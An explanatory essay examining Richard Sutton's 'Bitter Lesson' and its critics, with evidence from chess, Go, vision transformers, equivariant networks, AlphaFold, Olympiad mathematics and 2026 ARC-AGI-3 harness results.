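When computing power or data is scarce, researchers can make up for it by building their own knowledge into a program. Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued that this is nearly always a mistake in the long run. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he wrote that general methods that exploit computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin."

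### Sutton's argument

Sutton reasoned as follows:

- The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially.
- Researchers nevertheless plan as if their computing power were fixed. Their own knowledge of the subject then looks like one of the few ways to improve a program.
- Built-in knowledge always helps at first, and researchers enjoy adding it. Later the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge holds back further progress.
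- Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to take advantage of growing computation.

Search means trying many possibilities, such as lines of play in chess. Learning means adjusting a program from data or experience. Sutton thought both could use almost any amount of computation.

He granted that researchers could combine the two approaches. In practice, he thought, working on one leaves less time for the other, researchers grow attached to the one they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge makes programs too complicated to benefit from extra computation. He also thought that the contents of minds, such as ideas about space and objects, are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods that can discover them.

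An invented example illustrates the argument. A program built on expert knowledge starts at 40 points and gains 2 with each doubling of compute. Another program, which relies only on learning, starts at 10 and gains 5 with each doubling.

| Doublings of compute | Expert program | Learning program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 46 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 18 | 76 | 100 |

If compute doubles every year, a researcher with a three-year project should choose the expert program. The learning program catches up after ten years, and its lead then keeps growing. After 18 doublings, the expert program would need about 4,000 times more compute to match the learning program. Learning is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, like the switch from the LSTM to the transformer.

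### Cheaper computing and researchers' plans

Computing kept getting cheaper, but AI researchers did not always get more of it. Sutton wrote that massively more computation becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". By Moravec's account, AI programs got no faster between 1960 and 1990, so researchers who planned on a fixed amount of computing power were right for thirty years. Sutton's claim fits the years after 1990 much better.

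Falling prices also explain only a small part of deep learning's growth. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, or about 18 doublings. At the usual pace of Moore's Law, better chips explain only about three of those doublings. After three doublings, the expert program in the invented example is still well ahead. Most of the rest came from extra spending, which Sutton did not mention. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, expects Moore's Law to slow gradually and the bitter lesson to weaken as it does, but he guesses that computing power per dollar could still grow a millionfold or more over the next few decades.

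Expecting faster computers did not always lead researchers to general methods. Moravec, for example, still preferred more specialised methods to neural networks.

### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton supported his argument with four cases, one of which was chess. He wrote that massive search defeated Kasparov while most researchers were still trying to program human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, also contained a great deal of that understanding. Nielsen points out that it evaluated positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature, about rooks blocked by pawns, was critical in the second game of the match.

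Google DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself. That supports Sutton, but Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten such a program running on 1997 computers. He also objects that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so researchers cannot use the lesson to choose a method now. The lesson is also hard to refute, because whenever a program with built-in knowledge is ahead, a defender can say that a general method will overtake it later.

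Go is Sutton's best case, because AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and beat the version that had first trained on them. But Go also shows that faster computers help some kinds of search more than others. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, and a Go player about 250. Looking one move further ahead in Go therefore takes about 250 times more work, or eight doublings of computing power. At best, the standard shortcut for skipping bad lines reduces this to four doublings. Programmers needed new methods, including networks that learned to judge positions, before more computing power could produce a champion.

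Sutton's speech recognition example was a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He wrote that programs using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states with measurable probabilities, beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. He was right about the long-term trend, since later systems learned more and more from recordings. The competition itself is a weaker example, because Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon program that met DARPA's targets in 1976, searched a large network of possible sentences using a grammar and pronunciations that people had written.

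Sutton's last case was computer vision, where researchers had programmed computers to look for edges, cylinders and other hand-chosen features. Alexei Efros (2023), in *Engineering AI vs. Science AI*, estimated that deep learning made 80 per cent of the papers written before 2013 obsolete, though he emphasizes data more than compute. Vision researchers at Brown University (2026) agree that the lesson has held in their field. They add that programs working with three-dimensional objects seem to need much less data than those working with flat pictures, so a better choice of data may greatly reduce the training needed.

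Sutton acknowledged that modern vision networks still use convolution. Convolution has human knowledge built in too, because people designed it knowing that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. He gave no rule for telling in advance which designs build in harmful knowledge and which are part of a general method. If every design that survives counts as a general method, the lesson can't be wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the machine-learning researcher Max Welling soon published replies defending the human contribution.

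### Whether Sutton chose cases that fit

Three of Sutton's four cases come from fields that Moravec had also used, and Hanson objected in 1998 that these fields were in the part of AI most limited by computing power. Nielsen gives examples from outside that part, noting that people still program operating systems and pocket calculators by hand and that human understanding has sped up the factoring of large numbers far more than Moore's Law has. The planning software in Grace's survey also gained far more from better programs than from faster hardware.

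Nielsen argues that excluding calculators from AI, as a defender of the lesson might, would define AI as whatever people find hard to program by hand. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge is "weak or hard to express mathematically". This seems a sensible limit, since it covers photographs, speech and judging a Go position but leaves out factoring and parts of physics.

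Sutton does seem to have picked cases that fit his argument, although they cover much of what people mean by intelligence. Better evidence came after he published. GPT-3 appeared the following year and learned to translate and answer questions without anyone programming rules of grammar. Sutton had mentioned language only briefly, and he later said he was surprised that neural networks succeeded with it. He could not have chosen that result to suit his argument, though he came to doubt how well language models fit the lesson.

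### How the lesson differs from the hardware-bottleneck thesis

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when computers would match people. Sutton compared methods, without naming a date or an amount of computing power. If the learning program in the example levelled off at 80 points while people scored 100, it would still beat the expert program. Sutton's lesson would then be true, but that method would never produce human-level AI.

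Sutton did not think hardware was enough either. In his account of speech recognition, progress came when computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use." He was more explicit in a 2025 IBM interview, *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, where he described extra computing power as useful but not the core of intelligence.

If the bitter lesson is true, it mainly supports the view that compute was the binding constraint over long periods. General methods improve as compute grows, so the growth of compute limits how fast they improve, much as Moravec said. This holds only once researchers have a method that scales. Until then, extra money may do more good if it is spent on looking for such a method than on more compute.

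The lesson also partly supports the necessary reading. If the contents of a mind are too complex for people to write down, any feasible program has to come from search or learning, and both need a lot of computation, though Sutton did not say how much. The lesson does not support the sufficient reading, because nothing in his argument guarantees that someone will find the right method within ten years of the hardware becoming available. Researchers also could not use the lesson to choose between LSTMs and transformers, since both learn from data, and had to run experiments to find out which scaled better.

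### Twenty years of papers on computer vision

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far researchers had followed Sutton's advice. They took a random sample of 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models read each paper's title and abstract and gave it a score from 0 to 10 on five questions:

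- Does it rely on learning instead of hand engineering?
- Does it rely on search instead of rules of thumb?
- Does the method improve with more computation?
- Is the method general?
- Does it follow mathematical principles instead of imitating the brain?

Scores for learning and for improvement with computation rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. Scores for search did not rise in the same way. The three models' scores agreed fairly well on the first four questions but hardly at all on the last.

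Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total score with its citations. In 2015, each extra point was associated with about 15 per cent more citations, and the scores explained 17 per cent of the variation in citations. They concluded that the lesson had become increasingly important, but their figures suggest that its importance peaked. The share explained fell to 13 per cent in 2017 and 0.2 per cent in 2021, then recovered only to 9 per cent in 2024. The 2024 figure is especially weak evidence because they counted citations in July of that year, about a month after the conference.

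The rising scores are less informative than they look. The instructions to the language models listed deep learning and neural networks as examples of learning, and hand-crafted features as examples of the opposite, so a field that switched to deep learning was almost bound to score higher. The instructions also listed gradient descent as a kind of search. Nearly every neural network uses it, so it is hard to interpret the lack of a similar rise in search scores.

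Yousefi and Collins acknowledge that they had no scores from human experts to check the models against, and that abstracts leave out much of a paper. The models may also have learned during training which papers became famous. Above all, the study measures what researchers wrote about and cited, while Sutton's claim was about which programs work better. A popular method can attract citations for reasons other than how well it works.

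### Sutton's doubts about language models

By 2025 Sutton thought that language models might be among the methods his lesson predicts will be overtaken. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview published that September, he told Patel that the models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to surpass them, because such systems can keep collecting data after the supply of human text runs out.

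David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that developers had used up most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or would soon do so. They also argued that such data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. As an alternative, they proposed programs that act over long periods and learn from measurable results. A program that teaches Spanish, for example, could learn from its students' exam marks instead of an expert's opinion of its lessons.

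Silver and Sutton's main example was AlphaProof, which won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, using a program that checked each step. They thought existing technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", was already a powerful enough foundation for their plan. On that view, better algorithms had become a more urgent need than faster computers.

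Many people draw the opposite conclusion from Sutton's essay. Patel told Sutton that they had used it to justify larger language models, because predicting text was the only scalable way anyone had found to use enormous amounts of compute to learn about the world. Jon Barron (2023), a computer vision researcher, called these models "very strong evidence for scaling maximalism in AI".

The original essay supports this reply. In 2019 Sutton praised speech recognition programs for learning from huge training sets, and he also praised vision networks, which had learned from photographs labelled by people. He was warning then against knowledge that researchers program by hand, and by 2025 he had extended the warning to knowledge that a program learns from people's work. This new claim may prove right, because the supply of text is limited, but the speech and vision examples do not support it.

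Patel also asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle but had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people get locked into it. AlphaProof fits poorly with this answer because it started from human proofs. Reasoning models such as o3 also combine human knowledge with learning from experience, and they have improved quickly.

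Language may also be a poor match for Sutton's examples from games. A Go program can produce as many new games as its computers allow. Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that a language model cannot produce facts or new patterns of language in this way, and that people have to keep supplying them. If human knowledge is a large part of what the model is supposed to represent, the model can't do without it.

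### Sutton's plans in 2026

Sutton was more cautious in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said of language models that "we just have to see" whether another approach will replace them. He also presented his own design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"). An OaK agent would set itself small problems, as a baby does with a toy, learn a skill for solving each one, and learn what happens when it uses that skill. It would then plan with these skills instead of single movements.

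OaK needs networks that can keep learning without losing what they already know, and Sutton said that conventional deep learning can fail catastrophically at this. He had no large-scale version of OaK because researchers had not solved this problem. He still imagined that the core of an intelligent program might fit into five pages of code.

In July, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company called Oak Lab. Sutton said that deep learning methods need "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. A few days later, he told a conference in China that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or 20 years, according to Hu's *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026). In Sequoia Capital's podcast about the company, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said language models make up roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he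 and Javed called synthetic data "a big mistake".

The Decoder reported that Sutton and Javed eventually want to build a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time while drawing only 20 watts. Nvidia's H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and its 80 gigabytes of memory could hold less than a tenth of those parameters at one byte each. The plan therefore seems to need much more efficient hardware as well as new ideas.

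## The case for designed structure

People shape AI systems in several ways, and Sutton's warning does not apply equally to all of them. Designed structure comes in at least four kinds:

| Kind of structure | Example | Sutton's position in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions built into a network | Convolution, which applies the same detector everywhere in a picture | Warned against building in symmetries, but accepted convolution |
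| Explicit rules or symbols | Chess features written by experts | Attacked them directly |
| Programs wrapped around a model | Software that stores a model's notes and runs the code it writes | Did not discuss them |
| Objectives and training tasks | Rewarding a Go program for winning | Did not attack them |

A symmetry is a change that leaves some important property the same. Rotating a molecule, for example, doesn't change its energy. Sutton listed symmetries among the ideas that researchers should leave a program to discover. By his reasoning, a wrapper full of tricks for one game would also be a mistake, but a wrapper that gives a model a memory might count as a general method.

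### Brooks and Welling

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that general methods move human work instead of removing it, because people still choose the network's layout, the training routine and the labels. He called it "sleight of hand" to claim that AI succeeds without this work.

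Brooks gave the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People would not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Developers could build that ability into the network or collect and label enough pictures to teach it. Brooks counted both as building in knowledge.

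He wanted researchers to compare the total cost of each approach, including electricity, carbon emissions and human labour. He wrote that self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for their computers, while a brain needs 20. He also warned that learning everything from data would become too expensive for university departments, and he was right, at least for the largest models. He called this way of making progress unsustainable, but so far it has kept working for the companies that can afford it.

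The best reply to Brooks is that some human work is more reusable. A component for recognising colours helps only with vision, but Google researchers designed the transformer for translation and others have since used it for conversation, photographs and proteins. Even if general methods take as much ingenuity as special ones, each new task may need much less of it.

Max Welling, a machine-learning professor in Amsterdam who also worked for the chip maker Qualcomm, replied to Sutton in April 2019 with *Do we still need models or just more data and compute?* He agreed that researchers with plenty of data can rely on the data, but argued that human assumptions have to fill the gap when data are scarce. A flexible program can fit many patterns to a few examples, and most of those patterns will fail on new examples. A correct assumption rules out many of them in advance, though a wrong assumption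 can rule out the right pattern.

Welling thought games were favourable examples for Sutton's argument because a computer can generate as much data as needed by playing them. Data on rare traffic accidents are much harder to produce. Welling therefore favoured models of how the data arise, because parts of such a model can still apply when circumstances change.

A defender of Sutton can answer that data shortages often end. Developers can also use other people's data indirectly, by starting from a model that someone else has trained on a huge collection. Yan's *Bias is the Absence of Data* treats this as another way of acquiring training examples.

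In a blog post, den Hengst (2019) defended hand-made systems on practical grounds. Useful applications brought AI much of its funding and many of its datasets, and early vision programs with hand-made features showed how powerful learning from data could be. On this view, a method that later becomes obsolete may still have been the right thing to work on at the time.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

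Brooks made one claim that researchers could soon test. He wrote that forcing a network to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the computation required "by many orders of magnitude".

A vision transformer has to learn something close to this. It cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and processes them like the words of a sentence. Before training, it has no information about which patches are next to each other. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the design in 2020 and compared it with convolutional networks. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million contest photographs, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million photographs it did about as well, and with 300 million from a private Google collection it did better.

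The best vision transformer then classified 88.55 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, against 87.54 per cent for the best convolutional network in the comparison, with about a quarter of the training compute. Brooks was therefore wrong about compute, although the transformer needed more than 200 times as many photographs as the ImageNet contest supplied. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, takes the result as proof that "inductive priors can be bought with scale", meaning that enough data can replace built-in assumptions.

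Better training soon reduced the need for data. Within months, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook raised the score of a medium-sized vision transformer from 77.9 to 81.8 per cent using only the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. They did this largely by cropping, recolouring and blending the pictures during training. They knew that a recoloured dog is still a dog, and taught the network this through examples instead of building it into the design. This supports Brooks's point about where the human work goes.

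Convolutional networks later caught up. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained some on about 4 billion labelled images. The best reached 90.4 per cent on ImageNet, about the same as published results for vision transformers with similar compute. The team did not retrain the transformers, so a small difference either way would mean little. Still, the convolutional networks did not level off, although Sutton's argument would predict that designs with built-in knowledge do so while more general ones keep improving.

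Even a transformer has some built-in assumptions. Hill (2024), in *The Bittersweet Lesson*, points out that any network does if its layers are not fully connected, and when the input is an image, someone also has to decide how to divide it.

It is hard to guess which assumptions will stop being useful. Yan discusses WAFT, a program that works out how each point in a video moves from one frame to the next. WAFT does without the large table of similarities between points in the two frames that most earlier programs built, even though the table looked like an obvious advantage. It can do so because it starts from large vision models that already learned a great deal from other data. WAFT still depends on refining its answer repeatedly, though this looks less important. The error rate nearly doubled when its designers spent the same compute on a single direct prediction.

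### Symmetry in physics and proteins

Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist who works on machine learning, calls it a "bittersweet lesson" that general methods are powerful but some problems also need exact knowledge. Nielsen quotes his example of lattice field theory, in which physicists calculate how particles such as quarks behave on a grid of points. Cranmer called some of these problems nearly "hopeless with traditional deep learning", though they become solvable when researchers build the symmetries into the network. He suspected that a network without them might need exponentially more data and compute.

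The type of symmetry helps explain why. In these theories, physicists can change the description separately at every point on the grid without changing the physics. With only two choices at each point of a 16-by-16 grid, a single physical state can have more than 10^76 equivalent descriptions, and training could show a network only a tiny fraction of them. Rotational symmetry in a molecule is easier to teach because one rotation turns the whole molecule, and a modest number of rotated copies may be enough.

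Sutton's best answer is that such exact symmetries are rare outside physics. For example, nobody has an equation for all the ways to reword a sentence without changing its meaning.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested a symmetry of the easier kind. They trained networks to predict how solid objects move when they collide. If somebody rotates the whole scene, the correct prediction rotates with it. A network is equivariant when its design guarantees this:

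f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Here x is the scene, f is the network's calculation and g is the rotation. Predicting from the rotated scene has to give the same result as rotating the original prediction. Shifts and reflections work the same way.

Brehmer and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at training budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP. The equivariant network predicted better at every budget, by a similar factor. It also did better when training scenes were scarce, but the ordinary network could close that gap with enough passes through randomly rotated and shifted copies of the scenes.

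The four researchers had designed the equivariant network themselves, so they may have known better how to train it. They compared the networks by FLOP count, but two networks with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant one used graphics chips less efficiently. Both networks also had designed structure, since they had to move each object as a rigid whole. That assumption alone had improved the results substantially.

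Symmetry may help more in chemistry. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. They found that equivariant networks, which have symmetry built in, had better scaling exponents, so their advantage grew with compute.

A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether the advantage grows with compute. Suppose an ordinary network trained with compute C has a loss of 1/C^0.5. If building in symmetry halves the loss at every level of compute, the ordinary network always needs four times as much compute to match it. At Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, it would be two years behind. If symmetry instead raises the exponent to 0.6, the ordinary network needs about 6 times as much compute to match a symmetric network trained with 10^4 units, and about 40 times as much to match one trained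 with 10^8. Faster computers would then make the built-in knowledge more valuable, the opposite of what Sutton expected.

Other chemists are moving in Sutton's direction. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) notes a recent trend towards using ordinary networks when enough data is available, partly because equivariant ones are difficult to design. It presents TransIP, a transformer that learns the symmetry during training. People still supply the knowledge that the symmetry exists, but through the training method.

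Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won a 2020 contest for predicting protein shapes, had only about 170,000 known structures to learn from. It treated each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and a direction, and its calculations did not depend on the protein's orientation. When its designers removed this geometric form of attention, accuracy fell only slightly. It fell much more when they also stopped the program from repeatedly refining its predictions.

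AlphaFold 3, from 2024, predicts atom positions directly, and its design does not guarantee rotational symmetry. Instead, its training program rotates the examples at random. It also handles DNA, RNA and drug molecules, which AlphaFold 2's rigid pieces fit poorly.

AlphaFold 3 still contains plenty of designed structure. Its network compares parts of a molecule in groups of three, because the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. Giving the model more freedom also led to new errors. On one test with drug-like molecules, 4.4 per cent of its predictions had the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. It made these errors even though the designers had given it the correct form as an input and penalised mistakes when choosing among its predictions.

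### Marcus and hybrid systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols. In a neurosymbolic system, a network does part of the work and logical rules or ordinary program code do the rest. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call this the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning. They argue that large networks still have trouble reasoning reliably with symbols, and that more scaling will not be enough.

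Marcus thinks the industry has started to agree with him. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he said AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In a May post, Marcus (2026) called the trend "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. He had made a similar case in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. Both models can write and run code while answering a question. By xAI's own figures, Grok 4 answered about 25 per cent of the questions on a difficult academic test without tools and about 39 per cent with them.

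Sutton disagrees. He said that adding a symbolic, more hand-made part is "probably a mistake", according to Scientific American.

Much of this dispute depends on whether people or models write the symbols. For that test, xAI gave Grok 4 a general programming language rather than rules about physics or history, and the model wrote new programs as needed. This supports Marcus's claim that explicit symbols are useful for reasoning. It also fits Sutton's claim that people should not have to write down the contents of a mind.

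Marcus can reply that he never required people to write every rule, and that people did have to build the programming language. But his claim is then too broad to refute easily, because almost any useful computer system contains some ordinary code. A stronger test would be whether systems with more hand-written knowledge keep beating those with less, and mathematics provides some evidence on this.

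### Mathematics with and without formal tools

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, combined a language model with a program that deduces facts by fixed rules. The deduction program could get stuck until somebody drew an extra line or point on the diagram, so the language model suggested additions. Its designers tested several combinations on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad:

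| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Deduction program alone | 14 |
| Deduction program with suggestions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Deduction program with rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The learned suggestions beat the hand-written ones, as Sutton would expect, but the deduction program solved nearly half the problems without any suggestions. Shiven Sinha and colleagues later combined similar deduction rules with an algebraic method from the 1970s. Their program had no neural network and solved 21 of the problems on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. This kind of geometry has precise rules, so people could write down much of what a program needed.

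General models soon overtook hybrids on the full Olympiad, which also covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics. In 2024 AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry earned 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points. They read the problems in English and finished within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

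The problems differ from year to year, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Formal methods also remained competitive. The start-up Harmonic also solved five of the six problems from 2025, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

By 2026, general models were working on research problems. GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the hardest level of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1970s. The conjecture is that in any network that cannot be cut in two by removing one link, some set of loops covers every link exactly twice.

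These results favour Sutton on how to find proofs, but formal tools still have an advantage in checking them. If five of a model's 100 proofs are wrong, a reader who does not know which five has to check them all. Lean can reject a faulty formal proof automatically, however convincing it looks. Lean contains no hints about how to solve a particular problem, so it is much less specialised than the hand-written knowledge Sutton criticised.

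### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and tools. Its effect was especially large in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra took ARC-AGI-3, the test made of small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses.

The standard harness is nearly the same for every company's models. With it, the model selects which notes to carry from one move to the next. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of a long conversation, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

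| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best score with the adapter also cost 28 per cent less than the best score without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Without reasoning, Astra should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so a fuller record of the game probably explains much of the difference.

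The scoring exaggerates differences in efficiency. A level's score is the square of the human baseline divided by the model's number of moves:

score = (human moves / model's moves)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline to finish a level therefore scores 25 per cent on it. The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 may come partly from levels that Astra finished slowly in the standard harness, as well as levels it never finished.

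The adapter did not tell Astra how to play the games. OpenAI had explained in July that GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly in the official harness of the time because the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

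OpenAI trains its models with both features, so the official harness had removed something the models had learned to rely on. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the people who run the test partly agreed with it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considered general settings fair if any customer could use them, but he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test.

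A harness with such knowledge can work well on one game and fail on another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harness that researchers built after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize also released a harness that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human players' moves, to show how little a score on those games proves.

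Some harnesses seem to transfer better. NVIDIA first used its agent AVO to speed up programs for its graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory, and a supervising program redirects it when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5 as its model, AVO later completed all 183 levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a score of 100 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model alone scored 30.2 per cent, but on harder private games and at a different reasoning setting. NVIDIA warned against attributing the difference to AVO. Parts of AVO's game interface also came from VISTA, another system for ARC-AGI-3.

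### How long designed structure lasts

Developers often build ideas from useful harnesses into later models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which outside researchers first used to get better answers from GPT-3. OpenAI developed the idea internally and then sold it as o1. ARC Prize expects the best and most general harness ideas to follow the same path.

Scores with very simple harnesses rose steeply during 2026, which suggests that models can increasingly do without outside help. But a finished model's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so another program has to store what it learns about a game. Training can teach a model to use this memory well, but the model still needs it.

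Models can also design some of the structure themselves. In the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting guards' movements. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from letting an agent revise its own harness, including its memory, skills and tools. The useful structure in these cases is still explicit code or notes, but people no longer have to write it.

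How long people need to keep supplying structure depends on what it replaces. If it only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor, developers without it can catch up once their compute has grown by that factor. A tenfold increase takes a little over three years at Moravec's doubling rate, and about 20 months at the 4.1-fold annual growth in compute for large training runs. Building in structure can still be sensible for a company that needs a product this year, or for a research group that cannot afford more chips.

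Faster chips do not relieve a shortage of data as directly, because biologists have to determine protein structures in the laboratory and robot makers have to record movements in the real world. Human knowledge will therefore probably stay valuable for longer in both fields, although AlphaFold 3 shows that developers may be able to supply some of it by altering training examples. An exact symmetry is worth building into the network when each example has too many equivalent versions to train on, as in Cranmer's physics problems, or when it improves the scaling exponent, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found for forces between atoms.

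Reliability can justify designed structure even when data and compute are plentiful. An equivariant network's design guarantees consistent answers when a molecule is rotated, apart from rounding errors, while a network trained on rotated copies is only approximately consistent. Small inconsistencies can add up in a simulation with millions of steps. A proof checker similarly guarantees that each step of a formal proof is valid, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the question the mathematician meant to ask.
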